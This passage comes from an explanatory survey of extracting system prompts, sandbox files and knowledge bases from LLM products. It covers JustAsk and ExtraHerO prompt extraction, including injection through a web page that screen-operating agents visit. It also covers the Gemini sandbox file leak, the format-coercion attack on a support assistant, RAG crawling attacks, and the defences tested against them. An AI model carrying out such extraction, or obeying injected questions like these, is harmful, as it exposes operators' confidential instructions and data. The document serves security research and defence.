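That 0.872 also raises the mean, since the other four products averaged about 0.66. Zheng and colleagues don't state where they got the reference prompts for the three closed products, Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI. If the references came from public collections of leaked prompts, the scores measure agreement with someone else's extraction, which could be incomplete or out of date.

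The test supports the claim that an agent with a general list of question types can recover much of the substance of a commercial assistant's prompt, and that on average it does so better than the older methods. The test doesn't establish that the agent recovers whole prompts.

### How to tell a real prompt from an invented one

A model that refuses to reveal its prompt, or has none, can still write a convincing fake, because its training data included many system prompts and the product's name suggests roughly what the instructions would be. Hui and colleagues point out that a real attacker, unlike a researcher, won't know when an extraction has succeeded.

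The most direct check is to compare the recovered prompt with the developer's own text. Google publishes the source code of Gemini CLI, so the 0.872 came from a comparison with that code rather than with a model's answer. For Grok, JustAsk's text scored 0.89 against the prompt that xAI had published. Outsiders had taken apart the distributed Claude Code program and posted the prompts they found inside, and JustAsk's version of one subagent's prompt scored 0.94 against theirs. Both versions contained the same ban on changing files, and the outsiders' version came from the program itself, so the ban was not something a model had made up.

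These comparisons can still mislead. The published prompt may differ from the one in use, as it may have for Claude 3, and a model may have been trained on the published prompt and be reproducing it from memory. A larger problem is that the check works only for published prompts, which a thief could copy directly. For products whose prompts are unpublished, one has to assume that a method that worked on published prompts works too.

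Agreement across repeats does not prove that a recovered prompt is real, because a model can invent the same text every time. Anyone can check for agreement, as Yang and colleagues did with their seven-out-of-ten rule. But a model trained to describe itself as a helpful assistant that declines illegal requests will do so repeatedly, whether or not its prompt contains those instructions.

Agreement between different extraction methods is a harder test. A single question may suggest its own answer, as when a question about safety rules prompts the model to list some. If requests for a translation and a summary produce the same unusual rule, the wording of one question can't explain it. But both answers may still come from the model's training rather than its hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the check with two answers that mention a company's name, general principles and a refusal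 to help with harmful or illegal requests. The pair scores 0.891 on this check, but almost any assistant could have written either answer. Agreement on an odd detail, such as a specific refund limit, would be much better evidence than agreement on a principle.

As evidence that agreement tracks accuracy, Zheng and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt, in tests on four models where they knew the prompt. This is weaker than it looks, for two reasons:

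- They built the test prompts from what the same models had told JustAsk earlier. A model that ignored its prompt and described itself as usual would therefore have come close to the right answer.
- Even in these tests, agreement near the 0.7 threshold went with lower accuracy. Three of the models had agreement between 0.70 and 0.75 partway through the conversation, and their similarity to the true prompt was then between 0.58 and 0.65.

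The record-keeping also raises doubts because the caption and table for the full results don't match. According to the caption, the researchers recorded agreement across repeats for 2 models and agreement across question types for 32, but the table gives both scores for all 41. Zhang and colleagues made a better case for relying on agreement in 2023, because they trained their estimator on extractions from known prompts and then tested it on other prompts.

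A researcher who controls the system prompt can plant a secret in it to check whether at least that piece of extracted text is real. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a random code of 16 letters and digits and told them to protect it. An AI agent steered by a human then tried to extract the code, and succeeded with 296 of the models (82%). No model could have guessed such a code, so every exact match proves that the model disclosed it.

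A correct code doesn't prove that the rest of a recovered prompt is genuine. One model gave the real code along with credentials that weren't in its system prompt. Serpa and colleagues also caution that a model that reveals a meaningless code might not reveal information it recognises as sensitive.

The remaining check is to run the recovered prompt and see whether it behaves like the original. Hui and colleagues suggest this for real attacks, and Wei and Xue did it with their 50 clones. This check matters most to a copier, who wants a working product more than an accurate text. It can't show that the wording is right, because different prompts may produce similar answers, and it covers only the situations that are tested.

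### How a high similarity score can hide missing rules

Suppose an agent has recovered a prompt from the pharmacy's support bot. Both versions here are invented and shortened.

| Original | Recovered |
|---|---|
| You are Fern, the friendly assistant of a pharmacy chain. | You are Fern, a friendly assistant for a pharmacy chain. |
| Help customers check stock and understand the returns policy. | You help customers check stock and understand the returns policy. |
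| Answer politely, in short and plain sentences. | Keep answers polite, short and plain. |
| Send any question about a child's dose to a pharmacist. | Answer questions about medicines helpfully. |
| Pass refunds above £40 to a member of staff. | Help customers with refunds. |

The two texts have the same subject, the same tone and mostly the same vocabulary, so a score that compares their overall meaning would be high. But the recovered version is missing the two rules that the pharmacy had to think about, and a clone built from it would itself answer a parent's question about a dose.

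Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found the same problem. In one example, the original prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. On a common measure of word overlap, a version telling the agent to refuse scored 84.00 out of 100, while a version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 27.27.

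Comparing whole texts by meaning is better, but it doesn't solve the problem. In another example, the target was a warehouse stock bot's prompt, which described three functions and a rule about when to reorder. One older attack recovered only the bot's blank reporting form, with "N/A" for the product number, yet the result scored 82.91 for similarity.

Li and colleagues therefore add a score based on structural keywords. A language model reads the true prompt and lists its essential terms, such as the bot's name, its functions, their inputs and the constraints on its behaviour. The score is the percentage of these terms that appear in the recovered text. The blank form scored 42.85%. For the pharmacy, the list might be Fern, stock, returns policy, child's dose, pharmacist and £40. The recovered prompt contains three of these six terms, so it would score 50%.

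This count detects omissions but not additions. The new attack by Li and colleagues scored a perfect 100 on the stock bot, and the text it recovered includes all three functions and the reorder rule. But that text also includes instructions to consider supplier reliability, seasonality and regulatory compliance, which are not in the original. A recovered rule can also contain the right keyword and still be wrong.

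Their functionality measure can catch some of these errors because it compares the results when the original and the copy are given the same requests. For agents that operate a screen, it also checks whether the copy takes the same actions. For chatbots, however, Li and colleagues use ten general questions, such as what the bot's role is, and none of these would reveal that Fern's clone had lost its rule about children.

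### Attacks on agents that operate a screen

The attack, ExtraHerO, deals with two difficulties that PLeak did not face. Newer system prompts can run to thousands of tokens, with tool descriptions and step-by-step procedures, and some products don't reply in text. For example, an agent that operates a phone or web browser for its user may show only clicks and typing.

ExtraHerO starts from a generic outline of a system prompt, with places for the role, workflow, tools, output format and constraints. It first gets a rough version of the whole prompt, then works through the parts. After each answer, one model identifies what is still missing and another writes the next question to get it. Unlike JustAsk, which chooses among ways of asking, ExtraHerO mainly chooses what to ask about next.

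The program also checks for invented text during the attack. In each round, it divides the number of new tokens in its draft by the number of distinct tokens in the previous draft, and measures how much its notes on missing parts have changed. If the draft has stopped growing and the notes are stable, the program stops. If the draft keeps growing by 15% or more while the notes stay the same, the new text isn't filling the gaps. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is inventing text, so the program restarts with a different approach. The rule is a sensible warning sign, but it can't identify which sentences are false.

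They tested the attack on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 150 system prompts, and on six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers. For the agents, they put the questions on a web page, and each agent visited the page and typed its answers into a field there. This is prompt injection by a third party, like the hidden instruction in a job applicant's CV.

| Agent | Operates | Similarity to true prompt | Keywords recovered |
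|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82.5 | 76.9% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 82.5 | 33.3% |
| BrowserUse | Browser | 86.2 | 26.7% |
| SeeAct | Browser | 78.0 | 4.0% |
| Agent-S | Computer | 86.8 | 34.6% |
| UFO | Computer | 79.3 | 17.1% |

The similarity scores all fall within nine points of one another, but the share of recovered keywords ranges from 4% to 77%. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure for SeeAct to its very long tool descriptions. Older attacks that recovered no keywords still scored between 52.6 and 74.4 for similarity. These results are a reason to interpret JustAsk's average similarity of 0.66 on the four products other than Gemini CLI cautiously, although Li and colleagues computed similarity with a different model than Zheng and colleagues did, so the scales may not match.

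The last measure, adversarial utility, is how much a recovered prompt helps with a further attack. On the chatbot, a simple prompt injection worked 13.33% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.67% of the time with the one from ExtraHerO. Part of that gain probably didn't come from the stolen rules, because adding the output of the inversion model by Collin Zhang and his co-authors raised the success rate to 40.67%, even though that model recovered only 0.34% of the keywords. The injections with and without a recovered prompt were also worded differently, which may account for much of the gain.

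## Program code read out of Google Gemini's sandbox

When a chatbot recites its system prompt, the model writes the text itself, so researchers have to check whether it made the text up. A chatbot that runs code can also output copies of existing files. In August 2024 the security researchers Roni Carta and Justin Gardner used code to get a large program file out of Gemini, the Google chatbot formerly called Bard. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes how they did it. The title somewhat overstates the leak, because the source code belonged to Gemini's sandbox and not to the model.

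### Why running code exposes files

A text-only chatbot can't output a file that was never given to its model, such as the pharmacy's surrounding code. But to let a chatbot run Python programs, the operator has to provide a sandbox containing an interpreter (the software that executes them), libraries of ready-made functions and some disk space. The user's code can usually read the files there, as it could read the uploaded files of custom GPTs, so a user can obtain data that was never in the model's text.

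Suppose the pharmacy lets its bot draw price charts. A programmer sets up the sandbox by copying a folder from the server, and the folder happens to include a settings file with the database password. A customer who gets the bot to run a few lines of code can then read the password. Prompt extraction can't reveal it because it isn't in the system prompt.

### From a test program to a 579 MB file

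Carta and Gardner were taking part in bugSWAT, an event in Las Vegas where Google pays invited researchers to look for flaws in its products. Google gave them a preview of the next Gemini update and documentation for its new features. Gemini could write a Python program and offer a button to run it in the sandbox. Users could rewrite the program before running it, so the two researchers could run their own code without tricking the model.

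The sandbox used gVisor, Google software that sits between a program and the computer's operating system and handles the program's requests itself. This limits the damage a hostile program can do to the machine. Google offered $100,000 for a way out of the sandbox, but Carta and Gardner looked inside it for data that users weren't supposed to see, as a member of Google's security team had suggested.

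They had no command line, so they used Python's ordinary functions for listing folders and reading files, and found a single 579 MB program file. When they tried to print all of it at once, the sandbox froze until it timed out. They couldn't send it over the internet either, because the sandbox blocked every outside connection they tried. Instead, they printed the file in pieces through Gemini's normal output and reassembled it on their own computer, which took several hours.

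The network block worked, but it couldn't keep the file inside the sandbox, because a chatbot that shows users the results of their code has to let some data out. A limit on total output would have slowed the researchers further, but it would also have somewhat inconvenienced users with long results.

### What the file contained

Standard tools for taking programs apart revealed folders of Python code from google3, Google's internal code repository. Some of this code ran users' programs and formatted their charts, and other parts passed requests to Google services such as Flights and Maps. Google's security team had approved this Python code for public exposure well before launch, though the code looked secret because one file contained a random string meant to detect attempts to dump the script.

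The actual leak was a set of proto files, which define the structure of the messages that programs send one another. Carta lists 16 that relate to security, with names that refer to subjects such as credentials, permissions and identity. Another described how Google classifies user data. The files contained no user data, but Google considers them highly confidential because they give outsiders a fairly detailed picture of how its internal systems work.

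Google included the security proto files by accident. Its build system, which turns source code into a finished program, adds them automatically when it detects that a program might need them to enforce internal rules. The sandbox program didn't need them. Google's security team had reviewed the sandbox and cleared it for disclosure, so the reviewers must have missed the files. Perhaps they looked at the source code and not the finished program, though Carta doesn't explain how it happened.

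None of this would help much with building a copy of Gemini. Other software can run Python in a sandbox, and a copier who knows how Gemini sends requests to Google Flights still has no access to the service behind it. The proto files were more useful for probing Gemini itself. With them, the researchers could call the Google tools connected to the sandbox by writing their own messages, without going through the model.

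### What the researchers did not get

The file Carta and Gardner obtained held the program that executed Python code. The model ran outside the sandbox, so they did not get its weights. They also got no user data and did not break out of the sandbox.

The researchers did try to get more access from inside the sandbox. When a user pressed the run button, Gemini ran the code in a sandbox without a working connection to Google's services. When a user asked a question, such as one about flights, Gemini made a plan, wrote a program and ran it in a sandbox that could contact the services it needed. The researchers tried to use prompt injection at the planning stage to get their own code into a sandbox with these connections.

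With help from Google's security team, they occasionally seemed to succeed, but the results varied with the randomness of the model's output. They hoped to use the connections to reach a function that might read files on Google's internal systems, which would have been a top-priority flaw. Google's engineers found that code in the sandbox couldn't call that function. Google also treated everything in the sandbox as untrusted and filtered each tool call from outside.

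The isolation held. The mistake was in the packaging, which put the proto files inside the sandbox. Stronger isolation wouldn't have protected them, because isolation only limits what code in the sandbox can reach outside it. Google needed to inspect the finished program and remove anything the program didn't need.

By contrast, gaining root access (full administrator control) inside the Python sandbox of Microsoft's Copilot yielded "absolutely nothing", according to *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025). Researchers at the security company Eye Security had downloaded scripts from the sandbox before they found the flaw that gave them this access. The newly accessible folders held no interesting files, and Microsoft had patched every known way out of the sandbox. Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it moderate, too low for a bounty.

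A sandbox can still fail completely. In August 2026 the security research group Rubrik Zero Labs described an escape from Copilot's sandbox that gave an attacker a path to the victim's Microsoft 365 data.

### How Google handled the finding

Google's engineers worked alongside the researchers at these events. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes the same arrangement a year earlier, when participants could ask engineers to check the source code and say whether an idea was a dead end. When the researchers asked how Google signed certain requests, an engineer checked and found that the signing key was an ordinary sentence written into the code. After some debate in front of the researchers, Google paid them $1,000 for asking.

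In 2024 this access helped Carta and Gardner understand what they had found. They couldn't have known from the file alone that Google had approved the Python code but not the proto files. The code, which contained a string for detecting dumps, looked like the more serious leak.

Google gave them the event's Most Valuable Hacker award. The Las Vegas event had 16 participants. Google (2025) reports combined rewards of $370,000 for that event and a second one in Malaga that October. Carta doesn't give a figure for the Gemini finding. He published his account in March 2025, about seven months after the Las Vegas event, and left out some of the proto content for legal reasons. In April 2025, Google held its first bugSWAT devoted to AI, in Tokyo. The Tokyo event produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

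OpenAI's bug bounty rules, as quoted by Willison, reasonably exclude running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox as "an intended product feature". But the Gemini case shows that ordinary use of such a sandbox can expose confidential files, so a company also needs a way for people to report what they find there.

### Why a program file is better evidence than a model's account

A language model is very unlikely to invent a 579 MB program that standard tools can unpack into folders of consistent code. An outside source, Embrace The Red's early 2024 blog post *Exploring Google Bard's Data Visualization Feature (Code Interpreter)*, also shows a program file with the same name in the same place in Bard's sandbox. Google's engineers explained how the proto files had got into the program, which they could hardly have done if the files were fake.

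This advantage depends on whether the code really ran. Embrace The Red found that Bard often departed from the code it was given, and warned readers to check what had run in case Bard had made something up. If the model types out a list of files without running anything, the list is no more reliable than a system prompt the model recites. Carta and Gardner avoided this problem by editing the program themselves and running it with the button. Bernard had a different problem with Copilot, which corrupted program files when it offered them for download but left text files intact.

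The Python code from google3 was real, but Google had already decided that outsiders could see it, so finding it was less of a discovery than it seemed.

### ChatGPT's skills folder

In December 2025, ChatGPT gave a user a copy of files that the model itself used. *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI* (Willison, 2025) describes a new folder in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. It contained skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular kinds of task, sometimes with scripts. Willison learned of the folder from another user, Elias Judin, and got a compressed copy by asking ChatGPT for one.

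The skills covered spreadsheets, Word documents and PDFs. The PDF instructions told the model to turn each finished page into an image, look for defects such as black squares or cut-off text, and fix them before continuing.

Willison then asked for a PDF about the breeding season of the kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot. ChatGPT reported that it was reading its PDF guidelines, and took just over eleven minutes to finish. When it checked the page images, it found black squares where the font couldn't display the long vowels in "kākāpō", and switched to another font. This is good evidence that ChatGPT was using the instructions Willison had downloaded. Carta and Gardner didn't need such a test, because the file they took was the program that had been running their code.

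The skills would be more useful to someone copying a chatbot than Google's proto files. The skills are mostly plain-language instructions, and Willison points out that any language model tool that can read files should be able to use them. Still, OpenAI probably lost little, since Anthropic publishes very similar skills. A company whose skills described a method it had spent years developing would have more to lose.

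OpenAI would also have a harder time protecting ChatGPT's skills. Google could remove the proto files without affecting Gemini, because the sandbox program never needed them. OpenAI can't delete the skills folder, because ChatGPT has to read the skills to follow them. OpenAI could block downloads, but users might still get the contents through the chat, as with the files of custom GPTs.

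## A support assistant that disclosed its internal state and knowledge base

A customer-support bot needs access to order records and staff procedures, just as ChatGPT needs access to its skills. In November 2026 the security company Quarkslab published *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), which describes an assistant that kept its system prompt secret but disclosed much of this other material. A Quarkslab team attacked the assistant during a red team exercise, in which a company lets outsiders attack its systems to find weaknesses. The team attacked a pre-production version, which developers use to test changes before customers get them.

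### From 129 refusals to the first leak

The team made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129 failed. Those 129 all asked the assistant to describe itself. Some hid the request inside an ordinary customer's question, while others disguised its wording or imitated the output of a developer's debugging session.

The team then tried dictating the format of the answer. The first such attempt also failed, but the next, number 131, extracted some data. The format was JSON, which programs use to exchange data as labelled fields, and El Yadini calls the technique format coercion. The assistant answered an ordinary question about an insurance claim in a few sentences, but when the team asked the same question and requested raw JSON, it returned everything the claims tool had sent to the model.

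The pharmacy's bot could leak in the same way. Suppose its order lookup returns a delivery date, the customer's address, the supplier's name, a fraud score and a note from the warehouse. A customer who asks about her parcel normally sees only the delivery date. But the model has received the other fields too, and a request for the unprocessed record could reveal them all.

By varying the subject, the team obtained most of the assistant's internal structure:

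- the router, which decides which of several specialised agents handles a message, and the configuration of those agents
- the output of the safety classifier, a component that labels messages the operator may want to block
- the tool calls, with the arguments (the specific inputs) that the model had supplied
- documents from the knowledge base with their metadata, including procedures written for support staff

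The disclosed material may be more useful to a copier than the missing system prompt, because the staff procedures describe how the company actually handles its customers' problems. The tool calls show which data the service needs at each point. The classifier output is more useful to an attacker, who can reword a request and see whether the label changes.

To protect the client, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a replica, the support assistant of an invented health insurer called MediFail Health. The replica has a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier and four internal procedures. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab did not know which model the client used. El Yadini warns that the replica is simpler than the real target and shows how the attack works, not how often it succeeds. However, he could check the replica's answers against a configuration he knew.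 On the client's assistant, the team repeated promising requests in fresh sessions until they worked reliably. That is weaker evidence than a check against a known configuration, though the client could compare the results with its own system.

### Why the written rule missed it

The assistant's system prompt contained a guardrail, a rule meant to keep it from discussing its own workings. In El Yadini's words, such a rule "reads the question, not the answer". The assistant is there to answer questions about claims, and customers often have good reasons to ask for a list or a table, so the rule did not block the request. The model did as the user asked with the text it had, which included the raw tool result.

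The operator could also forbid JSON, but the assistant could still put the same fields in a table or a numbered list. Requests to compute something about hidden text got past the defensive instructions of custom GPTs for a similar reason. Anyone who writes such rules has to foresee every request that looks harmless but could produce a harmful answer.

The answers also carried a prefix that identified the software behind them as LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models. LangChain provides ready-made parts for calling tools, searching a knowledge base and coordinating agents. El Yadini does not blame it for the leak. A framework has to pass tool results to the model so that the model can use them, but the application controls what the customer sees. In the replica, the application's server returned the model's output unchanged. A developer could make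 the same mistake with another framework or without one.

He therefore recommends filtering the output, which he calls the only fix that holds. Code on the server checks each answer before it is sent and removes internal data, however the user worded the question. This is fairly easy for raw tool output, because the field names are known in advance, but harder for a staff procedure that the model has retold in its own words. Answers in another language got past Bing Chat's filter.

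"Only" also seems too strong. If the pharmacy's order lookup gave the model just the status and delivery date, the model couldn't reveal the fraud score in any format. Developers can't withhold all internal data, since the model needs some of it to do its work, but many tools return whole records because that was simplest to program.

### How repeated queries rebuild a knowledge base

Once the team found the right format, a small script was enough to collect the knowledge base one subject at a time. A large knowledge base takes more planning to extract, because each question retrieves only a few passages.

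The operator splits the documents in the collection into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system also turns each question into a vector and retrieves the *k* passages whose vectors are closest to it. The language model receives only those passages.

Each message an attacker sends therefore has to make the search return passages he doesn't have yet and make the model repeat them. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) call the part of the message that directs the search the information and the part that asks for the passages the command. Without an effective command, the bot may retrieve the pharmacy's staff memo but answer with only one sentence about refunds. A second request to repeat everything gains the attacker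 little if the subject is the same, because the search returns the same passages.

An extraction run then goes like this:

1. The attacker sends a message on some subject, and the search returns the *k* closest passages.
2. The model repeats them in its answer, or at least states what they contain.
3. The attacker compares the answer with his collection and keeps what is new.
4. He picks a subject that he hasn't covered and starts again.

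Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, write the attacker's goal as a formula. If *D* is the whole collection and *D*ₖ(*q*) is the set of passages that the search returns for query *q*, the share he has reached after *B* queries is

coverage = |*D*ₖ(*q*₁) ∪ … ∪ *D*ₖ(*q*_B)| / |*D*|.

The union counts each passage once, however often it comes up, so repeats cost a query and add nothing.

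If a collection holds 1,000 passages and each search returns five, an attacker who never got the same passage twice would retrieve them all in 200 queries. If each query instead returns five passages at random, any given passage has a 0.5% chance of appearing each time, and the expected coverage after *B* queries is 1 − 0.995^*B*.

| Queries sent | Passages returned, with repeats | Different passages collected | New passages expected from the next query |
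|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 500 | 394 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 633 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 865 | 0.7 |
| 600 | 3,000 | 951 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 993 | 0.03 |

Extracting half the collection takes 139 queries, and extracting nine tenths takes 460. The last few passages take many more queries to extract, but a copier can usually do without them.

Real searches turn up fewer new passages than random draws would, because similar questions retrieve the same passages. Yao and colleagues describe how two older methods stop finding new material. One continues from the latest answer and drifts into subjects the collection doesn't cover. The other builds questions from keywords in earlier answers and keeps returning to the same few topics.

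A better attacker would always send the query expected to return the most new passages. Yao and colleagues prove that this policy achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the coverage of the best possible strategy with the same number of queries. No outsider can follow it exactly, because calculating the expected gain requires seeing the collection. Their program, RAGCrawler, estimates the gain from a map of the facts it has gathered. If the map contains a cause and a remedy for two technical faults but only a cause for a third, the program sends a question about the missing remedy. It words its questions like a normal user's and never requests copies of documents.

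In tests on four collections and four language models, Yao and colleagues reached an average coverage of 66.8% within 1,000 queries, compared with about 46% for the best earlier attack. Coverage counts the passages that the system consulted, but an answer rarely repeats everything in them, so the attacker recovered a smaller share of the text. This was still enough to build a substitute assistant, whose answers had a similarity of up to 0.699 to the original's. That is a mediocre copy compared with the custom GPT clones that Wei and Xue built, though the two teams may have measured similarity on different scales.

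Attacks recover more when they openly demand the text. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports recovering up to 96.9% of a knowledge base with black-box access and a fixed number of queries. Its method extracted half of a collection with as few as about a seventh of the queries that earlier attacks needed. It makes new queries by altering passages it has already extracted, without using a language model, so it also takes little compute. A real attacker can't see how large the collection is, so he would not know that he had reached 96.9%, only that new passages had become rare.

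### A benchmark of six attacks and four defences

These success rates come from different collections, models and search settings, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Qi and colleagues published a benchmark in February 2026 that puts attacks and defences through the same tests. It uses four collections, containing about 112,000 medical conversations, 517,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, 26,000 items about Harry Potter and 1,300 about Pokémon. The tests cover three embedding models of different sizes (MiniLM, GTE-base and BGE-large) and four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B).

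They measured retrieval and generation separately. For retrieval, they divided the number of different target passages found by the total number of passages the search returned. For generation, they compared each answer with the passages it was based on, once by wording and once by meaning. They also used a combined measure, which counted the passages that the attack both retrieved and got the model to reproduce, and a success rate, which counted the queries that got an informative answer based on the collection.

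The table gives the retrieval score, averaged over the four collections. The last column shows the effect of a similarity threshold, a defence that discards passages not similar enough to the question.

| Attack | How it chooses subjects | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| RandToken | Random strings of tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
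| RandEmb | Text fitted to randomly chosen vectors of real sentences | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Text fitted to be far from what it has already extracted | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | New subjects, alternating with text next to extracted passages | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Natural questions about relevant topics | 24.5% | 31.3% |

These percentages measure how little an attack repeats itself, not how much of the knowledge base it retrieves. In the 1,000-passage example, the random attack would score 63% after 200 queries and 43% after 400, although the share of the collection it had retrieved would have grown from 63% to 87%. Qi and colleagues gave each attack 200 queries in the benchmark's cost comparison. At five passages per query, an attack could retrieve at most 1,000 of the 112,000 medical conversations, less than 1%, however high its score. IKEA probably appears to do better against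 the threshold because that defence reduces the number of passages returned, which is the measure's denominator.

DGEA ranked first, but it worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the target, which someone with black-box access wouldn't normally know. With a different model, its score on the Enron emails fell sharply, while IKEA and CopyBreak did about as well as before. Qi and colleagues also found that all six attacks improved when each query had to differ from the previous ones, in addition to whatever the attack already did about extracted passages. RandEmb improved most, from 56.9% to 71.8%.

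In the second half of the attack, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced passages more faithfully than the two smaller open models. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models being better at following instructions. All four models are from 2024. Newer models follow instructions better still, but developers have also trained them more heavily to refuse, so these results don't show whether newer models are more or less vulnerable.

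### How the defences did

Each defence acts at a different point between the question and the answer.

The query block has a separate language model read every incoming message and reject those that seem intended to extract documents. It stopped most queries from the five attacks that openly tell the model to repeat its passages. IKEA's messages got through because they contain no such command. The block checks only the question, which is the same weakness the support assistant's guardrail had.

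The similarity threshold limits which passages the search returns. Queries from RandEmb and DGEA read like nonsense and have similarities of only around 0.2 with even their closest passages, so a threshold of 0.3 removes many of their results. Queries from IKEA and CopyBreak score around 0.4 and mostly pass. A threshold of 0.5 or more stops nearly every attack almost entirely, but the search then also misses many passages that honest users need.

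Two defences act on the answer. The system block is an instruction not to reveal raw or private information from the retrieved documents, similar to the instructions that protect system prompts. It reduced copying by every attack except IKEA. The summary defence instructs the model to summarise the passages and include only what the question requires. In a test on Vietnamese medical texts, it cut the overlap in wording from 100% to about 4% for RandToken and from 99% to 13% for DGEA. The search returned as many different passages as before, so the model still received the private text, and only the instruction kept the model from copying it.

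IKEA got past most of these defences but recovered little of the original wording. On the Vietnamese texts, its answers shared less than 2% of their wording with the passages, even with no defence in place. This may protect the operator from somebody who plans to republish a textbook and needs the wording, but a rival building a support bot needs only the facts. Yao and colleagues built their substitute assistant using similarly innocent questions.

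An operator can also rewrite the whole collection in advance, so that the chatbot never handles the original wording. Qi and colleagues tested one such system, SAGE, on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections. It gave the best protection of the answer-stage defences they compared, though its answers still averaged 53.1 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the passages. They estimate that rewriting would cost about $6,100 for the Enron emails and $217 for the medical conversations, and take more than ten days for each, which they consider impractical for large collections. The cost seems modest for documents a company values, and the delay is probably the greater obstacle where documents change every week.

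Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection, and they leave coordinated defences to future work. Coşğun and colleagues tested a system that moderates both incoming queries and outgoing answers, and their attack still recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% of the collection, depending on the target. This is a reason for caution about El Yadini's output filter as well. A filter can recognise a tool's field names, which should not appear in an answer. But answers are supposed to contain passages from the knowledge base, so the filter needs a limit on how much of that text to allow.

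### Access rights in the search

The pharmacy's bot could reveal the staff memo about exceptions for regular customers only because the server's code had searched the staff memos on a customer's behalf. The search should return only what the person asking is allowed to read, because the model can't leak a passage it never receives, in any format or language. The code should take the person's role from the login, since anyone can claim in the chat to be a branch manager.

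Many systems were slow to do this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical document collection as "served through a search that does not know who is asking". Vector databases, the programs that store and search the vectors, shipped without the access controls that ordinary databases had developed over decades, and early releases of several did not require a password. The vectors need protection too, because researchers showed in 2023 that they could reconstruct most of a text from its vector.

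Checking access rights can make a search miss useful passages, run more slowly or need more storage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) compares the two obvious ways to do it. The first searches everything and then removes what the user may not see. If three of the five closest passages are staff memos, the pharmacy's customer is left with two, and the model never receives the sixth passage, which she may read and which answers her question. The code can fetch more candidates to make up for this, but then the search takes longer. The second keeps a separate index for each role, so no forbidden passage can turn up, but a passage that ten roles share has to be stored ten times. In a hospital, a search that misses a permitted record could change a treatment decision, so operators can't simply accept worse results.

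Links between documents can lead a user from a document they are allowed to see to one they are not. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists Retrieval Pivot, a system that rechecks the user's access rights each time it follows a link.

*ARBITER* (2025) describes a filter in which a language model decides which users may see which documents, so the operator doesn't have to label every document. The filter made the right decision 85% of the time on an artificial set of roles and documents. It could be useful as an additional check but would be poor as the only barrier, because an attacker can ask again in different words, whereas a label in the database gives the same result every time.

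Access rights do not stop every attack that goes through documents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a document the user is entitled to read may contain a prompt injection.

They also don't prevent a user from collecting everything he is allowed to read. If customers may see 400 of the pharmacy's 1,000 passages, a copier can't get the other 600, but with random draws he would have nine tenths of the 400 after about 184 queries. This hardly matters for a returns policy that is already on the website. It matters more for a company that sells access to its documents, because the passages its subscribers may read are the ones a copier wants. The company could limit each account to 20 questions a day, but 184 queries would then take ten days, or one day for somebody with ten accounts.

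## Seven defences tested, and why written prohibitions fail

The system prompt has to be in the model's text whenever it answers a customer, so an operator can't leave it out as it could a staff memo and has to try to stop the model from repeating it. Yang and colleagues found leaks in most of the 1,200 commercial apps they tried, then tested seven published defences. Those that stopped the leaks made the chatbot worse at its job, and much of the prompt still leaked under the defences that kept it useful.

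### How LeakBench scores a defence

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, LeakBench, contains 50 system prompts for common tasks, taken from public collections. They ran the prompts on three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and used 200 attack messages for each model. Some messages came from online enthusiasts and others from earlier research, including PLeak's computed queries. To check whether the chatbots still performed their tasks, the researchers also prepared about 100 harmless questions for each prompt, or roughly 5,000 in total.

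Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for leakage and usefulness. The leakage score measured how much the answer to an attack had in common with the real system prompt, with 1 meaning almost nothing. The usefulness score measured how well the answer to a harmless question followed the system prompt and helped the user. Yang and colleagues also calculated the semantic similarity between the leaked text and the prompt, and used GPT-4.1 to compare answers given with and without a defence for accuracy, completeness, tone, sentiment and meaning.

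These are the main results for Llama 3.1.

| Defence | What it does | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | Scatters rare or irrelevant words around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Repeated prefix | Puts a long, meaningless repetition before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| Fake prompt | Adds a decoy that is easy to extract | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| Local lookup | Limits how long a passage the model may quote | 7.09 | 7.59 |
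| PromptKeeper | Checks each answer and replaces suspicious ones | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with learned vectors at the input | 1.12 | 5.34 |
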